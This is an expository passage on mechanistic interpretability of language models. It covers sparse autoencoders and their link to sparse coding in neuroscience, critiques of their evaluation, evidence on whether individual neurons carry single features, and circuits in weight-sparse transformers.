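If a network's features are in superposition, an analyst has to look for directions in its activity instead of reading single neurons. Elhage and colleagues saw this as a sparse coding problem in which the neurons' activity is the data and the analyst computes a sparse code for it. Neuroscientists usually treat the neurons themselves as a sparse code for an image.

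The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which Bricken and colleagues applied to a small transformer and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) to Pythia-70M. It describes an activity vector **x** as a sum of learned directions **d**ᵢ:

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …  with *fᵢ* = ReLU(**w**ᵢ·**x** + *cᵢ*)

Training adjusts the directions, weights and biases to make this quantity small on average:

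|**x** − **b** − Σ*fᵢ***d**ᵢ|² + *λ* Σ*fᵢ*

This is almost the same objective as in Olshausen and Field's 1996 model:

| | 1996 model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Data | patches of photographs | activity of a trained network |
| Description | weighted sum of a few dictionary elements | the same |
| Dictionary | can be overcomplete | usually overcomplete |
| How it finds the activities | a search for each input | one pass through an encoder |
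| What the activities stand for | firing of model neurons | quantities the analyst computes |

The single pass is an approximation that can miss features, as the earlier two-pixel example shows. To match the best code there, the encoder's third unit has to stay silent for the patches (3, 0) and (0, 4) but respond at 4.5 to their sum, (3, 4). It can do this only with a threshold of at least 4.5. When the patch fades to (1.5, 2), the unit's input no longer exceeds the threshold, so the unit is silent, whereas a full search would have given it an activity of 2.

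*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as trading some precision for speed. Bricken and colleagues wanted the speed because they trained on 8 billion activity vectors. They also worried that a full search might be powerful enough to find features that the network itself, with its simple layers, could not access, which would make a weaker encoder a safer guide to what the network uses.

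In the 1996 model, we could interpret *λ* as the energy cost of a spike. In a sparse autoencoder, the analyst chooses *λ* after the network under study has finished training. Changing it changes the features the autoencoder finds, but not the network's activations. Sparse features in the dictionary are therefore not evidence that the network's own neurons fire sparsely, or that anything like an energy cost shaped them.

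The analyst also chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activity of 512 neurons into as few as 512 features and as many as 131,072. Larger dictionaries tend to divide a feature into narrower ones, a problem known as feature splitting, so 131,072 is not a count of what the network represents.

### Do a model's features form a dictionary?

Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that the features add up to the network's activity. Some interpretability researchers object that this need not be true even if each feature is a single number that a linear reader can recover. For example, a model might represent a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits might read the "elephant" direction to retrieve facts about elephants, while others read the "large" direction, which the model also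 uses for houses.

The model uses both kinds of feature, but the animal features alone already add up to the whole activity vector, and so do the attributes. A dictionary with both would produce twice the vector unless it halved all the values, and then neither set would match what the circuits read. If the dictionary has only the attributes, a simple circuit for elephant facts appears to have fifty inputs, and if it has only the animals, a circuit that reads size appears to have a thousand.

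Some reply that the attributes are the true features and "elephant" is just a name for a bundle of them. An elephant and a rabbit with identical attributes would have the same vector in this model, so it doesn't represent elephants separately from their attributes. Defenders of the objection accept this but answer that the elephant direction still matters for understanding the circuits that use it. Others suggest choosing the shortest description for each input, so that an unusually cute rabbit would be "rabbit" plus a little "cute". This keeps both sets of features, but the dictionary is no longer fixed.

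A more radical response is to decompose the network's weights instead of its activity. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) does this, and its tests include the toy model with five features in two dimensions. It repeats an argument by Braun and colleagues that such methods avoid feature splitting in a layer that only applies a linear map, because one component describes the whole map however many features pass through it. Success in a toy model is modest evidence, but the method addresses the objection directly by looking for what the circuits do before defining the features.

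The animal example is invented, so its importance depends on how often real networks use overlapping descriptions like this. Shi and colleagues cite studies that found a related problem in language models, where some concepts extend over several dimensions and some quantities vary along curves. Assigning each feature one direction is too simple for these cases, though nobody knows how common they are.

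### How well sparse autoencoders work

Many designs have moved away from the L1 penalty, which makes active features respond too weakly. Some keep a fixed number of features for each input, and others learn a threshold for each feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and found no design that was best for every purpose. They cite a test on artificial data with 128 known features, where a fixed-number autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

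A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also used artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activity, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activity patterns they had constrained to random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting named properties, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing a model's behaviour.

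The trained features may still be meaningful, but the near-tie shows that these scores can't establish it, which weakens a good deal of earlier evidence for the method.

Simpler tools often match or outperform sparse autoencoders when the analyst already knows what to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for controlling which language a Llama model writes in. Adding the difference between the model's average activity in two conditions scored 84.5, while the same procedure with a sparse autoencoder's features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues still see a use for sparse autoencoders in exploration, where nobody has named the feature in advance and there is no average difference to compute.

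## Whether single neurons in trained networks carry single features

Learned dictionaries are an uncertain guide to a network's features, so the neurons themselves may be worth re-examining. The claim that neurons line up with features can mean any of three things, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The strongest claim is that every neuron stands for one feature. Barlow's neuron doctrine comes closest to this claim in neuroscience. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the claim as the traditional view of artificial networks, but it is hard to find anyone who still defends it for ordinary language models.

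A weaker claim is that some neurons represent one feature while others in the same layer represent several. Chris Olah and colleagues argued for this in 2020 after studying image classifiers. Supporters of this claim do appeal to the brain. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues found neurons that respond to particular famous people in CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, and compared them with concept cells in human patients.

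The third claim is that neurons are a good enough basis for tracing a network's computations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defends this claim on the grounds that an activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the argument doesn't need an analogy with brains. The claim could hold even if every neuron had several meanings, provided that only a few neurons matter for any one task.

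### Making neurons compete

Olah's group found neurons that seemed to detect curves, dog heads or cars. Nick Cammarata and colleagues then studied a handful of the curve detectors in two papers and used seven lines of evidence to confirm what these neurons respond to. But image classifiers also contain polysemantic neurons, such as one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws.

Language models seem to have even more of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce their number by changing the activation function. Their replacement, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of a softmax over the whole layer:

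SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

The shares have a fixed total, so a strongly driven neuron weakens the others. Elhage and colleagues call this lateral inhibition, a term from neuroscience. They also point to sparse coding models of V1, and suspect these became popular largely because their learned features are so easy to interpret.

SoLU penalises features that are spread over several neurons. Here are two features that drive a layer of eight neurons equally hard, worked from the formula:

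| Input to the eight neurons | Length of input | Length after SoLU | Length after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.03 | 2.83 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.37 | 2.83 |

The feature with its own neuron comes out of SoLU almost three times as strong as the one spread over four neurons. But models with SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU. As the last column shows, this step rescales both features to the same length, which cancels the penalty on the spread-out feature. They point out that a model with both steps computes exactly what it would without the softmax's division by the total. The competition changes the activity a researcher sees, but later layers receive the rescaled version.

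To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to understand, the researchers compared SoLU models of five sizes, from one layer to 64, with ordinary models of the same sizes. Some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model the neurons came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses.

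In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, which had about 50 billion parameters, the share was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it. With only 60 neurons in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that small. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model, so SoLU wasn't responsible for the whole improvement.

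Elhage and colleagues also found signs that the LayerNorm step lets neurons carry other features in their weak activity. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Far more of the weak responses were unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded. They later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their rating method, because a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly may have others when it fires weakly.

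The SoLU results support the claim that some neurons have one main feature, at least when they are very active. They also suggest that mixing features in neurons helps a network, since performance fell when SoLU suppressed features spread across neurons and recovered when LayerNorm restored them.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs for a particular task, rather than what a given neuron responds to. A set of units that can reproduce a model's behaviour on a task is called a circuit.

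Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. For each of four versions of the task, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find circuits, then tested each circuit on 40 new pairs.

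They scored every unit by its estimated effect on the model's preference between the two verb forms, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and replaced the activity of all the others with its average over the dataset. Two measures describe how good the circuit is. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that remains when only the circuit works normally. If the full model favours the correct verb by 4 units, the circuit alone by 3.6, and a model with everything averaged by 0, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is averaged and everything else works normally, so despite the name, a good circuit has a completeness close to zero.

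Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared sparse autoencoders with the wrong set of numbers. Each transformer layer has a block of neurons called an MLP, which computes the neurons' activations, multiplies them by a matrix, and adds the result, the MLP output, to the residual stream. Many studies treated the coordinates of this output as the "neurons", but no activation function acts on those coordinates, and the matrix spreads each neuron's effect over them. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and outgoing weights of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 appears as one number in the activations but adds four numbers to the output: 1.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Llama's MLP output has 4,096 coordinates, so one important neuron can make many of them look important.

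Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good ones built from MLP outputs, which removed most of the apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by estimating each unit's effect with RelP instead of the usual method, integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages a unit's influence over several steps between two inputs. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that match them on the current input, then traces effects back through this simpler model in one pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

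These circuits are less simple than they sound. The 200 neurons explain only the choice between singular and plural, because averaging preserves whatever all the sentences have in common, such as the expectation that a verb comes next. The connections between neurons are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%.

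They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons that were important for that question and picked out 23 whose descriptions, written earlier by an automatic system, were especially meaningful. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activity of just one neuron from the capital group could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

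### Does a small circuit need neurons with one meaning?

The results are strong evidence that neurons are useful units for tracing computation. They are also evidence that the neuron axes are special, since rotating the activations would probably spread each neuron's effect over many axes. But they don't show that a neuron has only one meaning.

In the earlier code, two of ten neurons are active for each of 45 unrelated inputs, so any two patterns differ in at most four neurons. A task that only requires telling two inputs apart therefore needs a circuit of at most four neurons for perfect faithfulness, even though each neuron responds to nine inputs. Sparse activity is enough to produce small circuits on a narrow task. A neuron could also respond to both plural subjects and chemical formulas, and tests on sentences about parents and secretaries would not reveal its response to the formulas.

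Some of the neuron groups in Arora and colleagues' examples include neurons that don't closely match the group's label. The group they call "Dallas" includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the group for saying "Austin" includes one for words ending in "un". These neurons help with the Dallas question, but their role there doesn't fully describe what they respond to.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) also examined neurons' other responses. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input through a few active features. Many of these features were copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In late layers of the 13 transcoders studied, such copies typically accounted for around half of all feature activity, but they were almost absent in the early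 layers of some models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the copies also tended to reappear when they retrained a transcoder from a different random start. They argue that neurons may be the only consistent structure that transcoders find in an MLP. This fits their smaller dictionaries better than their larger ones. With 32,000 features, 78% of those that recurred between runs were copies of neurons, compared with 48% at a million features.

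The results on interpretability are more mixed. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when firing at their strongest, but clearly harder over their full range of activity. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical transcoder feature that matched a neuron was active only about a third as often as that neuron, so it captured only part of what the neuron does.

A neuron in these models can also have two meanings, one for each sign of its activity. Its activity is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The input directions that cause the two responses are almost at right angles, so they can represent quite different things. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two features. Arora and colleagues likewise label the neurons in their circuits as positive or negative.

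Neurons do worst on rare features. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect 1,500 particular two-word phrases. The best neurons separated text with a phrase from text without it almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. But the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, it did in 75.6% of cases. An analyst can therefore read a feature from a neuron that mostly responds to something else. In a Gemma 4 model that divides its MLPs into many separate blocks, and so has many more neurons, the figure for neurons rose to 20.1%. We would expect this if neurons mix features partly because there are too few neurons.

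An independent study by Shabalin and Piotrowski mostly supports using neurons as units for tracing. They kept only the most active neurons for each token, around 50, and trained one linear correction to the result. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than when transcoders replaced the MLPs, even though the transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs more accurately. However, in circuits of 10 to 100 features per token, one family of transcoders did better than neurons, while a simpler type did not.

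### Training with most weights at zero

A different approach is to train a network whose neurons have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small transformers that learned to write Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at most points in the network.

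The earlier moving-spot example shows why limiting the number of connections might favour aligned neurons. In the aligned code, each neuron reads one feature and sends it to one reader, which takes four weights of size 1. After the 45-degree rotation, each neuron reads both features and each reader needs both neurons, which takes eight weights of size 0.71. Weight decay still penalises the two codes equally, but a limit on the number of weights favours the aligned one.

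Gao and colleagues made up 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it well with everything else held at its average activity. Their usual target was a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code.

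The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a researcher might be able to find it without knowing the task in advance.

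Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction supports their explanation better than the circuit's small size does.

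Training and running these models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as for ordinary models of the same ability, partly because graphics chips run only slightly faster when weights are zero. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. To try to get around this, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

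Limiting connections mattered more here than limiting firing. Making activity sparser helped a little at first, but beyond a certain point it worsened the trade-off between ability and readable circuits. With few connections, more neurons could be active at once without becoming polysemantic. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that saving spikes gives neurons single meanings, although a brain also has reasons to save on wiring.

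The design also partly guarantees small circuits. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an online note about the project, points out that sparse weights automatically mean sparse circuits if the neurons and residual stream coordinates are treated as the features. So the meaning of the neurons needs a separate check. Gao and colleagues examined parts of the quotation-mark circuit across all their training data and found that some, but not all, had exactly one meaning. In more complex tasks, a concept was often spread over several units that also did other things, though to a much smaller extent than in ordinary models.

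### Circuits that the model may not use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three language tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model. On the third, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 units. Since the search can find a circuit for a behaviour the model never learned, it may also find the wrong circuit for a behaviour the model did learn.

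In some cases, the isolated circuit seems to have worked differently from the full model. One unit was active for male names in the full model but had negative activity for female names once the rest of the network was removed. In another test, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences with two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where the names differed in gender. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model still gave the right answer about 81% of the time.

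The criticism concerns the search for circuits, and Drori says it leaves open whether training with few weights is a good idea. Drori also set the removed units to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. With averages, even choosing between "he" and "she" took around 100 units.

One commenter on Drori's post suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neuron circuits has the same fault. With enough units to remove, some combination of removals may happen to cancel out and give the right answer. Arora and colleagues' method seems less vulnerable, because it ranks neurons by their estimated effects rather than searching for the best-scoring combination. They also tested the effect of removing the circuit itself. Learned features don't avoid the problem either. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful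 Circuits* describes a toy model in which transcoders that span several layers turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports similarly small circuits in a model that completes children's stories. For 15 of 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach at least 95% of the model's original probability for the next word, and the median was 12. Removing a circuit of 20 neurons typically cut that probability to about an eighth, while removing 11 random neurons in one test hardly changed it. But each circuit was fitted to a single prompt, so it is even weaker evidence of what a neuron does elsewhere than a circuit for a whole task would be.

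In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed, so they didn't have to choose a task. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a number". A rule passed if, on new text, it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect and the places it excluded accounted for no more than a quarter.

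| Model | Weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The gap between sparse and ordinary models is large, and it can't come from a search that fits a circuit to one task. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed. Some may have a meaning the rules couldn't express, because a rule could refer only to nearby tokens and not, for example, to whether a phrase describes a person.

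The test also shows how much a neuron's label can leave out. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds mainly to numbers, so "detects digits" would be a fair label. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found separate rules for its nine incoming weights, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted", but some of its weights suppress it for verbs of thinking. Both neurons come close to having a single meaning, and both are in models whose training allowed very few connections.
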